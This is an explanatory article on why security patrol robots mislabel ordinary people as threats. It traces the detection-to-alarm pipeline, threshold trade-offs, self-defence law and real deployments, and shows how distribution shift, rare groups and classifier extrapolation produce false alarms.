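# How robots mistake ordinary people for threats, and how training data coverage affects the error

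## How a robot decides that a person is a threat

A patrol robot is a wheeled or legged machine that carries cameras and usually a loudspeaker around a car park, warehouse or housing complex, replacing or assisting a human guard. Some patrol robots only send pictures to a remote operator, while others run software that picks out which passers-by need attention. A threat label is an output of this software that marks a person as intending harm, or being about to cause it, to other people, property or the robot. A false threat label is one applied to a person who poses no threat.

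The software that judges whether a person is a threat learns mostly from examples, which leave out much of what ordinary people do. A dataset's coverage is the extent to which it contains the people, behaviours and conditions that the robot will encounter in use. Poor coverage is one reason why a robot mistakes a harmless person for a dangerous one. Public records of a patrol robot's own classifier making this mistake are scarce, so much of the evidence comes from related systems: fixed cameras that search for weapons, self-driving cars, and robots that steer through crowds.

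In an invented example, a patrol robot is rolling through a hospital car park at two in the morning. A woman who has just finished her shift has dropped her keys and is crouching between two parked cars, feeling for them under the driver's door by the light of her phone.

### From the camera to the alarm

The robot first has to sense her. The K5, an outdoor robot from the Silicon Valley company Knightscope, has all-round high-definition video, thermal imaging and number-plate recognition, according to the company's sales page, *The Autonomous Security Force*. A thermal camera like the K5's would show her as a warm shape wedged between two cold ones, with most of her body out of view.

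Next a detector, usually a neural network, draws a box around each person in the picture and gives it a confidence score. The software then discards weak detections. The pipeline behind *HUI360* (2026), a dataset that shows people from a robot's viewpoint, drops a person if the box is too small or its confidence too low, if the person's outline covers too few pixels, or if the pose software finds too few body points. A woman with only her back and one arm visible might fail any of those tests. Lidar (laser ranging) can miss people too. In a demonstration in *Factorized Spatio-Temporal Convolutions for Human Pose Estimation from Planar Lidar* (2026), a service robot using lidar detected the nearer of two people but missed the other, who was partly hidden behind the first, because its model cannot place two people on the same ray.

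Tracking links detections over time so that the software treats them as one person with a history. The lidar robot does this with a Kalman filter, which combines a person's predicted position with the latest measured one. Tracks break easily. The *HUI360* pipeline ends one when the area that a person's outline shares with another's is more than 70% of the area the two cover together, or when more than 95% of the person's outline lies inside the other. If the woman drops out of sight behind a bumper and the robot starts a new track when she reappears, it no longer has the record of her walking over from the staff entrance with a bag on her shoulder.

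The software then estimates her pose and looks for objects. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (2026) describes a system for shop cameras that marks 17 points on each body and compares the wrists with the shoulders and hips, since a hand that moves toward the torso may be hiding something. A separate recogniser identifies what the hand holds. Object recognition failed at Kenwood High School in Maryland, where a fixed-camera system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Unlike a wall camera, a robot also moves, so the woman grows and shifts in its view as it approaches, even if she keeps still. *Recognizing Actions from Robotic View for Natural Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) handles this with two branches, one for the person's action and one for the relative motion of person and robot, and averages their outputs.

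Something like a judgment of behaviour begins only at this stage, and designs differ a great deal. *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026), also about fixed cameras, computes features from the body points and passes them to a classifier whose workings a person can inspect. In the shop system, a filter that needs little computation runs on every frame. When it flags someone, the system sends five frames from the last five seconds to a vision-language model (a model trained on images and text that can describe a scene). The system then waits ten seconds before it can send frames of the same person again, so that normal browsing does not trigger repeated calls to the model. When the woman in the car park finds her keys and slips them into her coat, she makes the kind of movement that such a filter flags.

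Some designs ignore what the person is doing. In *SafeGuard ASF*, Canh, Viet and colleagues (2026) describe a humanoid patrol robot that their company, Strike Robotics, is developing for factories that run without staff. The robot raises an intruder alert when someone is in a restricted zone, outside the permitted hours, and not authorised to be there. To check authorisation, a network turns the person's appearance into a list of 512 numbers and compares it with stored lists for the staff, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The threshold for a match is 0.7. The rule is sensible enough in an empty factory, where nobody ought to be, but in a hospital car park that closes to the public at night it would flag every lost visitor, and perhaps also a nurse whose new winter coat has lowered her similarity to 0.68.

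When the software weighs behaviour, it usually produces a number called the threat score. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the general method for robots that must detect unusual situations of any kind. There are too few examples of unusual situations to train an ordinary classifier, so the designer builds a function *s* that scores each observation *o*, then picks a threshold τ. If *s*(*o*) > τ, the output is "anomaly"; otherwise it is "nominal". A threat classifier has the same last step, with "threat" in place of "anomaly". The score need not be a probability, so a score of 0.6 does not by itself mean that six in ten people with that score are dangerous.

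A robot can act on the label it gives a person without anyone's approval. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a research patrol robot set off simulated phone calls, emails and a siren after identifying an anomaly. The delay from picture to explanation or alert ranged from 2.5 to 25.2 seconds, with 84% of responses within 14 seconds. That is long enough for the woman to find her keys and stand up before the siren goes off.

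### False threat labels and missed threats

Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and the woman scores 0.64, based on her crouch, the hour and her hand under the car door. The robot gives her a false threat label. The operator, tired of such alarms, raises the threshold to 0.70, and the robot no longer labels her. But it also doesn't label a man two rows away who is working at a lock with a screwdriver and has scored 0.67. He is a missed threat, which means a person who poses a threat but gets no label.

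If the scores stay the same, moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error only at the risk of increasing the other. Reducing both requires scores that separate the two people better, which depends on what the model has learned. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) describes this trade-off for alarms about faults in robots, not about people. Adjusting an alarm threshold removes many false alarms, but the setting is subjective and may suppress a true alarm that occurs only once. If the false alarms remain, operators who get too many of them lose trust in the robot.

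The two errors also harm different people, the car's owner when the robot misses a threat and the woman when it falsely labels her as one. The robot's maker or its customer sets the threshold, and the woman is the only one of these parties without a contract.

### Threats and hazards

When engineers talk about robot safety, they mostly mean preventing hazards, situations in which the robot may hurt a person. In 2016, a Knightscope robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre rolled over a 16-month-old boy's foot, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. The robot endangered the boy, and no one would have called him a threat. Research such as *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) tries to prevent such accidents. Its software predicts how a person near a robot arm will move, and in every real-world trial the arm stopped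 completely before the operator could reach it.

Robots use much of the same machinery (detection, tracking, pose estimation) to avoid injuring people and to identify threats, so designers can easily carry habits from one task to the other. One habit that doesn't carry over is assuming the worst when in doubt. It is sound for preventing injuries, since an arm that halts for no reason delays production by only a few seconds. But a patrol robot that assumes the worst about an ordinary person drives up to her, challenges her and calls a guard, so its caution harms the person it was supposed to protect.

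Canh and colleagues class intruders as hazards, along with fires and overheating pipes. That may be convenient for planning a patrol. But a false alarm about an intruder, unlike one about a pipe, can wrong an innocent person, whom the robot may approach and question.

### What counts as a threat

An opinion piece in Observer in April 2026 gave the example of someone pulling hard at a car door at three in the morning. The person may be stealing the car or may own it, and the picture can be the same in both cases because it doesn't show ownership or intention. Labeling the person a "threat" therefore involves a judgment that goes beyond what any camera records, and that judgment is partly legal and moral.

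*Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) treats the robot as the possible threat and considers when a person may use force against it under the law of self-defence. The paper describes every self-defence situation by three roles: the threat, the protector and the protectee. A man who fights off a human attacker is (human, human, self). The paper focuses on (robot, human, self), in which a person defends himself or herself against a robot.

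According to their summary, US law sets two main conditions. The protector must reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent, and the response must be proportional to the threat. A person with limited information can hold a reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong, and the person's past, such as a history of abuse, affects what counts as reasonable. Imminence is stricter, since force used before the danger arrives or after it has passed does not count as self-defence. Proportionality hardly protects the robot, because it is property with no right to preserve itself. A person may therefore be justified in destroying it even when the danger to the person is fairly small.

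Zhu and colleagues then describe three encounters in which the robot behaves properly by the usual standards of its designers:

- A robot walks quietly behind a tired person at night, at what its software treats as a considerate distance, and then speeds up to pass.
- A robot that tries to stay visible keeps itself in the middle of a person's view while that person is trying to read the numbers on passing buses.
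- A legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and drops into its "safe mode", which is to sit down on the pavement, and this sudden movement alarms the person further.

In each case, they argue, a frightened person who struck the robot would be justified. That is a strong conclusion to draw from hypothetical cases. They note that state laws differ, and a court would want the facts. But even if the argument holds only some of the time, it is a problem for a threat classifier.

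Suppose the same woman hears a motor behind her in the dark, turns, sees a machine coming at her and swings her bag at it. The software correctly recognises a blow, and harm to the robot falls within the definition of a threat, but she may have been within her rights. ASIS International's *Lessons Learned from Letting the DroneDogs Out* describes an intruder whose movements could be similar. In December 2023, a robot dog at a utility yard in California found a woman with bolt cutters who had cut through the perimeter fence. She threw rocks at the robot, tried to push it over, chased it and then went for some spools of copper cable. The two women could look much alike in a few seconds of body points. The differences are the cut fence, the bolt cutters and who approached whom.

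Even the order of events can change who the threat is. Zhu and colleagues cite *Rowe v. United States*, in which a man kicked another man, stepped back, and was then confronted with a knife. Stepping back restored the first man's right to self-defence, because people understand it as leaving the fight. A classifier would have to give that step as much weight as the court did.

In practice, patrol robots often use a looser standard than imminent harm. The Star's *Two robots are patrolling downtown parking garages in the US* (2024) describes two robots in Denver car parks that counted down from five when a person lingered too long, then called human guards. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary* describes a student-built patrol system that flags a person who is lying down, loitering or trespassing. These categories describe unwelcome behaviour, but they start to function as threat labels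 once a guard arrives expecting trouble. At a hospital, a person lying on the ground is quite likely to need a doctor.

### What patrol robots do on their own

Robot guards are not yet common, and many trials have been short. Proof News, a non-profit outlet that investigates AI's social effects, found at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015, and at least 13 of them had ended. Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) reported the count on 19 August, and 404 Media carried the full investigation. There is still demand, however. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) reports that robot dogs now guard some of the largest American data centres.

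Observer claimed that "robots observe, humans decide" wherever such machines operate, and this is true of several of them. Undaunted, an Atlanta company, runs robot dogs at apartment complexes and building sites. Hoodline's *Atlanta Robo Dog Stalks Castleberry Hill Sends Trespassers Running* (2026) reports that a remote monitoring centre verifies each alert before a robot goes out. A person speaks through every robot, according to the company's founder in IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta*. The robot dog in the Californian utility yard sends its video to people, who start any response themselves. Asylon builds it on a Boston Dynamics machine, and Boston Dynamics' licence forbids customers to arm it.

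Salem, Oregon, clearly separated detecting a person from judging their behaviour when it rented robots from Daxbot for a car park in February 2026. According to the City of Salem's *Security Robot to Launch at Pringle Parkade* (2026), the robot only had to detect a person. Live monitoring then began, and a Daxbot employee judged whether the behaviour was "acceptable or unacceptable". The robot was to move on if the person was walking or getting into a car, and the monitor would call guards or the emergency number for theft or vandalism. Salem Reporter's *City tests security robots in Salem parking garage* adds that the robots could play a recorded order to leave the premises at once. Whether a person was treated as a threat would therefore depend on the employee's eyesight and judgement, not on a threat classifier. The trial ended in April for lack of further funding.

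Other makers advertise more independence, and their claims contradict Observer's rule. Knightscope's page lists seven levels of response, and the first three run without a person. Software sorts events and closes the routine ones, and automated voice warnings play "at the threshold of escalation". Human analysts verify the events that the software sends them. An analyst may therefore never see a threat that the software has closed as routine, and a harmless person may hear a warning before anyone has looked at her. Knightscope says 90% of conventional security alerts are noise, but its page gives no figure for how often its own warnings go to people who have done nothing.

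AITX, a competitor, makes stronger claims in its advertising. Security Today's *AITX ROAMEO™ and SARA™* (2026) describes a patrol vehicle joined to an AI agent that evaluates events, talks to people on the spot and escalates incidents automatically. According to SecurityInformed's launch coverage (2024), the agent takes over from control-room staff in reviewing footage, assessing the situation and deciding whether to speak to the person or notify the site's managers or the police. These descriptions are the maker's own, and the product may do less than advertised.

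The Ukrainian outlet Fraza reports in *Роботи-поліцейські почали патрулювати вулиці Шеньчженя* that a robotic police post in the Bantian area of Shenzhen, China, is meant to recognise suspicious behaviour without constant control by an operator. Fraza found nothing to suggest that the robots may detain people or use force. None of the other patrol robots described here has that authority either. The more independent ones can speak, sound an alarm and summon people who have it.

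It is hard to tell from the public record how well security robots judge when to act. Dublin, Ohio, ended its Knightscope trial in a downtown park in May after less than ten months, and a city spokeswoman told Proof News that the robot had not identified a single criminal incident. The robot may have missed some incidents, or there may have been few to find. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, explained the industry's troubles more generally. She told Proof News that AI decision systems do well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" as soon as they encounter something outside their training data.

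## What makes human behaviour out of distribution

An input is out of distribution (OOD) when it differs from a model's training examples in a way that makes the model's output unreliable. A man in a wheelchair can be OOD for a threat classifier simply because the training clips include no wheelchairs, even though nothing about him or his behaviour is unusual.

### How the data and the site can differ

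*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem in standard machine learning notation. For a threat classifier, *x* is what the robot's sensors record about a person, and *y* is the correct label, either "threat" or "no threat". The training data are pairs of *x* and *y* from a distribution p_train(x, y), and training produces a function *f* that predicts *y* from *x*. On site, the pairs come from another distribution, p_test(x, y). Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift.

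Either distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is the mix of people and behaviour in front of the sensors, and p(y | x) is the chance that someone who looks and moves like *x* is a threat. p(y) is the share of people who are threats, and p(x | y) describes how threats and harmless people each look and move. The types of shift differ in which factor changes. The human examples below are invented.

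In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a robot trained on footage with no wheelchair users is deployed outside a rehabilitation clinic. The mix of people has changed, but a wheelchair user is no more likely to be a threat than before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) separates global covariate shift, which affects the whole population, from local covariate shift, which affects only part of it. Nightfall is a global shift because it alters every image, while the arrival of wheelchair users is a local one. If there are few of them, the robot could misclassify every one with little effect on its overall accuracy. A basic correction is to weight each training example by p_test(x)/p_train(x), so that people who are common on site but scarce in the data count for more, but this cannot help with wheelchair users when the data contain none.

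In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Say that half the clips in a training set show violence, and the robot then patrols a library where one visitor in a thousand is violent. Violence looks the same in both, but it is far rarer at the library. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes a correction that uses Bayes' theorem. It multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's new share to its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the classifier gives a visitor a 90% chance of being violent, the corrected figure is

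(0.9 × 0.001/0.5) / (0.9 × 0.001/0.5 + 0.1 × 0.999/0.5) ≈ 0.009

or just under 1%. The correction needs no new footage. It does need a score that really is a probability, and an estimate of the base rate, which is the share of people encountered who really are threats. Harmless visitors must also look like the harmless people in the clips, and that condition fails if the clips left out wheelchair users.

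In concept shift, the relationship between the input *x* and the label *y* changes, so the same picture needs a different label. An airport marshaller who draws a hand across the throat is telling the pilot to cut the engines, but the same gesture outside a bar can be a threat to kill. A classifier trained on street footage would mark the marshaller as dangerous, and training it on more street footage would reinforce the mistake. *Shift Happens* calls this type of shift hard to adapt to because the relationship has changed in an unknown way.

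Sinha and colleagues say one cause of concept shift is a change in an important feature that the data leave out. For the throat gesture, that feature is the place. If *x* also recorded the place, the gesture could have one meaning on the airfield and another outside the bar, and the classifier would learn the difference from footage of both. Wildlife researchers have tried something similar. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Sara Beery, who works on identifying animals in camera images, said that some species look so alike that even an expert may need to know where and when a picture was taken to tell them apart. Models that learned which species to expect where and when were about 10% more accurate.

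Different kinds of shift also occur together. If a robot's alarms double after it moves to a new site, the site may have more dangerous people (label shift) or more harmless people who look unusual (covariate shift). Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish the two, so someone has to find out what the people in the footage were doing.

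### Rare people in a matching dataset

A classifier can fail even when p_train and p_test are identical. Sinha and colleagues call this second view of the problem functional uncertainty. It concerns which inputs a particular trained model can be trusted on. A finite dataset represents rare inputs badly, even when engineers sample it faithfully. If one passer-by in 5,000 walks with a white cane, a random sample of 10,000 passers-by will contain two such people on average, and about 13.5% of samples that size will contain none.

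Results from automated driving show how large the effect can be. In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) retrained existing detectors on all 18 object classes in nuScenes, a public driving dataset in which the most common class has 1,670 times as many annotations as the rarest. They scored each class by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. One lidar detector scored 86.3 on adults and 0.1 on children. The training data included children, but with fewer than 5,000 annotations. This gap isn't visible in the usual nuScenes benchmark, which merges adults, children, police officers and construction workers into a single "pedestrian" class made up mostly of adults.

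A detector that scores 0.1 for children may still detect them but label them as something else. Ma and colleagues found that a system combining lidar with a camera confused the rare kinds of pedestrian mostly with adults. A car should brake for either, so they treat this confusion as a milder error than missing the child. For a patrol robot, it could be a serious error if the software takes a nine-year-old rattling car doors for a grown man. Their best system raised the score for children to 32.1, compared with 89.2 for adults. They suspect that perspective causes part of the remaining gap, because a small child near the camera looks much like a tall adult far away.

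A network can make mistakes even on its training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested an image classifier that got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. A network's confidence score is also a poor guide to which inputs it can handle, because networks are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar ones.

### A term without an agreed definition

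Sinha and colleagues admit that "out of distribution" (OOD) has no generally accepted, precise definition. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) separate four meanings of the term and warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases.

Whether the man in the wheelchair is out of distribution (OOD) depends on the definition. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, "distribution" should refer to labels for most tasks, so an input is OOD if its true class is missing from the training data. The man is then in distribution, because "no threat" is one of the classifier's classes. The survey makes an exception for applications that were never meant to transfer to new surroundings, such as game-playing AI, where "distribution" should refer to inputs. He is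 OOD under this second definition. A maker using the label definition could truthfully report excellent results even if its robot misjudged every wheelchair user it met.

Definitions based on inputs don't draw a clear boundary between what is in distribution and what is out of it. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These figures don't show at which step the pictures became out of distribution. Guérin and colleagues also cite work showing that, with data as complex as images, even ordinary test images lie outside the region that the training images span. Under a strict input-based definition, only the training images would then be clearly in distribution.

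Counting similar training examples also can't establish whether a behaviour is out of distribution. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out that a lack of samples is different from a low probability density. In a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with many dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample falls in a thin shell some distance from it. A passer-by who was average in every measured respect could therefore be at the point of highest density and still have no near neighbour in the data.

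Large pretrained models add a difficulty because their makers often keep the training data private. *Contextures* (2025) argues that these datasets are so big that a test example is very unlikely to be missing from them, and that researchers need only study changes in the proportions of different groups. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) instead argues that no fixed training set can cover an open-ended world, and defines OOD separately for each stage of training. If a model's pretraining images included wheelchairs but the security clips for its final training did not, the man would be in distribution for pretraining and OOD for final training. This definition seems more useful for a threat classifier, since the model may recognise a wheelchair but have no examples of how wheelchair users normally behave in a car park.

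Guérin and colleagues propose asking whether the model gets an input wrong, rather than whether the input is OOD. They call the set of inputs that a model classifies correctly its scope. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024), which considers software that recognises runways from the air, similarly ties the definition of OOD to whether engineers can rely on the model's predictions. When Guérin and colleagues tested classifiers on images from unfamiliar classes, even a perfect detector of such images would in most cases have missed more than 7% of the classifiers' errors, because those errors occurred on images from familiar classes. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that real OOD detectors have a further weakness, because nobody should expect a classifier that has learned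 only known classes to recognise unfamiliar ones.

Engineers can therefore measure a lot without agreeing on what "out of distribution" means. They can choose a group of people or a condition, collect labelled examples and report the model's error rate on them. They can also decide in advance how low the accuracy must be before they treat that group or condition as beyond the model's competence. Another method is to change one thing at a time. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) did this for robots that handle objects, editing the camera image to swap the background, add a distracting item or introduce an object absent from training. An equivalent test for threat labels might keep a person's movements the same and change only their coat.

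### Judging the whole robot

A classifier's error rate doesn't measure how much harm its errors do. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should judge the whole robot and not just the model inside it. Machine-learning researchers typically measure how far a model's accuracy drops on a batch of independent test inputs. A robot uses its model in a loop, in which each output can lead to an action and each action affects the next input. Some errors also do more harm than others. A delivery drone, one of their two running examples, can safely miss an unfamiliar bird in the distance but not a tree right in front of it. And because a robot must always do something, it needs a fallback, a cautious action for when its model may be unreliable. Even the fallback can be dangerous, for instance if the drone is meant to land but is above a busy road.

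The argument applies well to threat labels, because a false label does much less harm if it stays in a log than if a siren follows it. The robot's own actions can also push people's behaviour out of distribution. If a robot drives up to the woman looking for her keys, she may back away or run, and footage of people running from robots is probably scarcer than footage of people crouching. Sinha and colleagues describe the same effect with a drone. Engineers collect data on how others react while the drone flies slowly, then fly it aggressively, and the predictions become dangerously inaccurate. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) includes this effect in its definition of the OOD problem for robots, which covers changes in histories, tasks and physical dynamics as well as in what the robot observes.

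Sinha and colleagues divide the work into three timescales. The shortest is a single decision, in which the robot has to detect that its model is unreliable on the current input and act accordingly before harm occurs. A patrol robot has to do this before it speaks to anyone.

Errors tend to cluster within an episode, such as one delivery or one night's patrol. Engineers usually train on a shuffled mixture of weather from many trips, but a vehicle will probably meet only one kind on any given trip. Suppose a robot mislabels 1% of harmless people as threats over a year, all of them on the one night in ten when it rains and everybody has a hood up. If equal numbers of people pass every night, it mislabels 10% of them on rainy nights. Checking the same person in thirty successive frames would not help much, because the hood is in all thirty. But the robot has some control over what it meets.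 A drone can avoid abrupt manoeuvres in conditions where it has little training data, and a patrol robot could keep its distance.

The longest timescale is the data lifecycle, in which engineers deploy the robot, collect recordings, retrain the model and deploy it again. A robot cannot store everything, so someone must decide what to keep. Sinha and colleagues warn against saving data only after an incident, because a reliable system rarely fails outright even when its components often err. A patrol robot that kept only confirmed break-ins would discard the footage of ordinary people that its classifier's training data lacks.

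The position paper uses imagined robots and reports no experiments, so it does not show that robots designed this way make fewer mistakes. It also does not settle how to work out the effect of one doubtful prediction on everything that depends on it.

### What more data can settle

Some behaviour is present in the training data but rare. Beery's camera images contain far more raccoons at night than by day, and her model identified the daytime ones much less well, even though it had trained on some. It had learned to associate raccoons with darkness. More daytime pictures should weaken that association, and she thinks representative training data is probably the best remedy in general, usually much better than clever training methods. The added examples need to be new. Ma and colleagues report that an earlier method, which copied rare objects from one driving scene and pasted them into others,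 helped with moderately rare classes but not much with strollers, of which the data contained only a few.

A classifier can fail on familiar behaviour in a new place for two reasons. One is that it has learned the background along with the behaviour. Beery gives the example of a captioning model that reported a herd of sheep on an empty green hillside. In a benchmark she helped to build, a species classifier scored about 16% lower on cameras that were absent from its training. A classifier that had seen people crouch only in gardens might misjudge the woman in the car park for this reason, and footage from more places would teach it to ignore the tarmac. The other reason is that the place changes the meaning of the behaviour, as with the marshaller's gesture, and the classifier must instead learn to take the place into account. More footage helps in both cases, provided that it includes the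 place and is labelled correctly.

People are often partly hidden from view. Partly hidden objects are common in driving data, yet detectors still miss them more often than visible ones. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a lidar detector found 96.2% of objects that were at least 80% visible and 84.1% of those that were less than 40% visible. Adding a camera changed the lower figure by less than one percentage point. More training examples may help a model infer a body from a shoulder, but they cannot show what a hidden hand is holding. To find out, the robot can move to get a better view.

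Even a perfect view of a man with his hand in his pocket does not show whether he is about to pull a knife. Suppose that one in 100,000 men who stand like this is about to do so. More images of such men would let a classifier estimate that rate more accurately, but would not show which man has the knife. With enough images of ordinary men in this pose, the classifier should still give every such man the same very low threat score and label none of them a threat. If it does label them, the likely cause is a gap in training coverage, which more data can close. The classifier will still miss the man with the knife, and an operator who lowers the threshold far enough to catch him will also label the other 99,999 as threats.

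For other behaviour, hidden intention does produce false threat labels that no dataset can remove. If one in three people who pull hard at a car door at three in the morning is a thief, that is surely high enough to justify calling a guard, but two out of three calls will be about the car's owner. In general, if a fraction *q* of the people who produce the same *x* are threats, any classifier that sees only *x* will be wrong about at least a fraction *q* or 1 − *q* of them, whichever is smaller, however much training data it has.

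This also limits the proposal to measure errors instead of unfamiliarity. Guérin and colleagues assume that every input has one correct answer, which is reasonable for photographs of cats and trucks but not for people pulling at car doors. Engineers can measure how often the classifier is wrong about such people, but no monitor can identify from the picture which people the classifier is wrong about. Only a further observation, such as a key in the person's hand or a staff member's number plate, can distinguish the thief from the owner. A guard could also ask over the loudspeaker whether the person needs help, but in this example two out of three people questioned would be owners.

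## How unfamiliar behaviour turns into a threat label

The software may give either a high or a low threat score to a person unlike anyone in its training data. *Representation–Behavior Alignment for Explainable Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports mistakes in both directions by a general video model that wasn't trained to find abnormal events. The model gave an ordinary sports video an anomaly score of 0.82 out of 1, apparently because a player was bending over with other people nearby. It gave a disorderly crowd, which the dataset labels abnormal, a score of 0.03 and described it as a normal gathering or parade.

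Something must therefore raise a harmless stranger's score. This can happen in at least five ways, and engineers need to know which one is responsible, because footage that fixes one may not help with another.

### A classifier without a "don't know"

A closed-set classifier must assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. In *From Skeletons to Semantics*, Sethupathy, Dumka and Schagen (2026) describe one for fixed cameras, which their company, Sopra Steria, built as a demonstrator. The system reduces each person to a moving skeleton and divides all its probability among 60 or 120 actions. It raises an alert when the combined probability of the "danger" actions, which include punching, kicking and pushing, exceeds 30%.

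Suppose the list has no class for sign language, and a woman signs energetically to a friend. The network might give 12% to punching, 10% to pushing and 9% to kicking. These add up to 31%, which triggers an alert even though the other 69% is on harmless actions. If the network had spread its probability evenly over 60 actions, those three would have got only 5% in total. The missing class therefore leads to an alert only if the network also favours violent actions.

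One reason why it might do so is extrapolation. Imagine a much simpler classifier that judges people only by the speed of their arms, *s*, in metres per second. It has learned from clips with speeds between 0.5 and 2.5, and its formula is

p(threat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(*s* − 1.5)))

An arm moving at 1 metre per second gets a threat score of 0.27, and the fastest arm in the clips gets 0.88. A man flapping at a wasp at 4 metres per second scores 0.99. No clip shows anyone moving that fast, so the near-certainty comes entirely from the shape of the curve. A man standing still is also outside the range of the clips, but he scores 0.05.

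Neural networks can extrapolate in the same way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks made of ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every class is a linear function of the input. An input multiplied by ever larger numbers eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the class scores change at constant rates, so the gap between the leading class and the others grows without limit. The softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, depends on the exponentials of those gaps, so the leading class's probability approaches 1.

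The proof covers almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no two classes have scores that change in exactly the same way. It also implies that dividing all the scores by a constant, a common treatment for overconfidence, only delays the rise in confidence. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because the classifier's confidence on these inputs is high.

Under the theorem, the confident label could be either "threat" or "no threat". Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, since pixel values have a maximum. The software sets no maximum for speeds and joint positions, although the human body limits both. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a real classifier will be confidently wrong about a man with a wasp.

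Engineers can test for extrapolation by exaggerating a harmless movement in small steps and watching the threat score. If the score keeps rising past the speed of the fastest training clip, the alarm comes from extrapolation. The obvious remedy is to add footage of harmless people moving fast to the training data. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give equal confidence to all classes on images of noise, which lowered their confidence on some unrelated photographs. But a man with a wasp looks nothing like noise, so his score might not change. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose probability outweighs all the others far from the training data. The man could then be labelled "none of these", and the robot could use its fallback.

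### A detector that flags whatever is new

An anomaly detector is trained on normal examples and flags whatever differs from them. On the first snowy morning of winter, it flags a father pulling a sledge through the car park because he is unlike anyone in its training footage. Its designers intended it to do this, and the error arises only when someone treats the flag as a threat label.

The scene itself can also be new. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested what happens when a detector for fixed cameras is moved to another place. He used four standard image networks to turn each video frame from four public datasets, mostly of campus walkways, into a list of numbers. A test frame's anomaly score was 1 minus its average similarity to the five most similar normal frames from training. He measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores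 higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The average AUC was 0.704 when the training and test frames came from the same dataset, and 0.499 when they came from different ones. The DINOv2 network had the best result on a familiar scene, 0.901, and the worst average on new ones, 0.490. Rashidi concludes that it "has learned the camera, not the concept of anomaly". A second scoring method gave almost the same drop on three of the datasets, so the choice of formula probably didn't cause the drop.

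To count false alarms, Rashidi assumed ten frames a second and set the threshold to catch 90% of abnormal frames. The median was 26,406 false alarms an hour on familiar scenes and 32,456 on new ones. Flagging 90% of frames at random would produce 32,400 false alarms in an hour when nothing abnormal happened, so on new scenes the detector did about as well as random flagging.

These figures are based on frames, and a man who stays in view for one minute can account for 600 of them. *From Frames to Events* (2026) argues that evaluating frames in isolation is an inadequate way to judge systems for real use. Rashidi's detector was also deliberately simple, with no training on movement, and he accepts that more elaborate methods might give different numbers. His study is better evidence that knowledge of one scene fails to carry over to another than of how many alarms a commercial product would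 raise.

Rashidi's test provides little evidence about how detectors judge people, because the detector compared whole pictures and may have been reacting to paving and walls. Other designs can react to the background too. One of the detectors compared in *ComplexVAD* (2025) raised many false alarms on swaying tree branches. Rashidi also writes that "rarity is not threat", and even the events correctly flagged in his test are not threats, since the datasets count a bicycle on a footpath or a person running as abnormal.

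Wider coverage may help a little. Detectors trained on ShanghaiTech, the only one of the four datasets with many scenes, averaged about 0.56 on the other three, while detectors trained on those three averaged 0.42 on ShanghaiTech. But ShanghaiTech may be the hardest to judge, and 0.56 is close to chance. A patrol robot sees changing views all night, so it could have the same difficulty with unfamiliar scenes within a single shift, although Rashidi tested only fixed cameras.

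If this mechanism is at work, all kinds of harmless but unfamiliar things set off the alarm, including some scenes with no person in them, and the false alarms become less frequent once similar footage is added to the normal examples. Rashidi suggests updating the detector with a short recording from the new camera. That should reduce false alarms caused by the paving and walls, but sledges could still trigger them because a short recording made in October won't show any.

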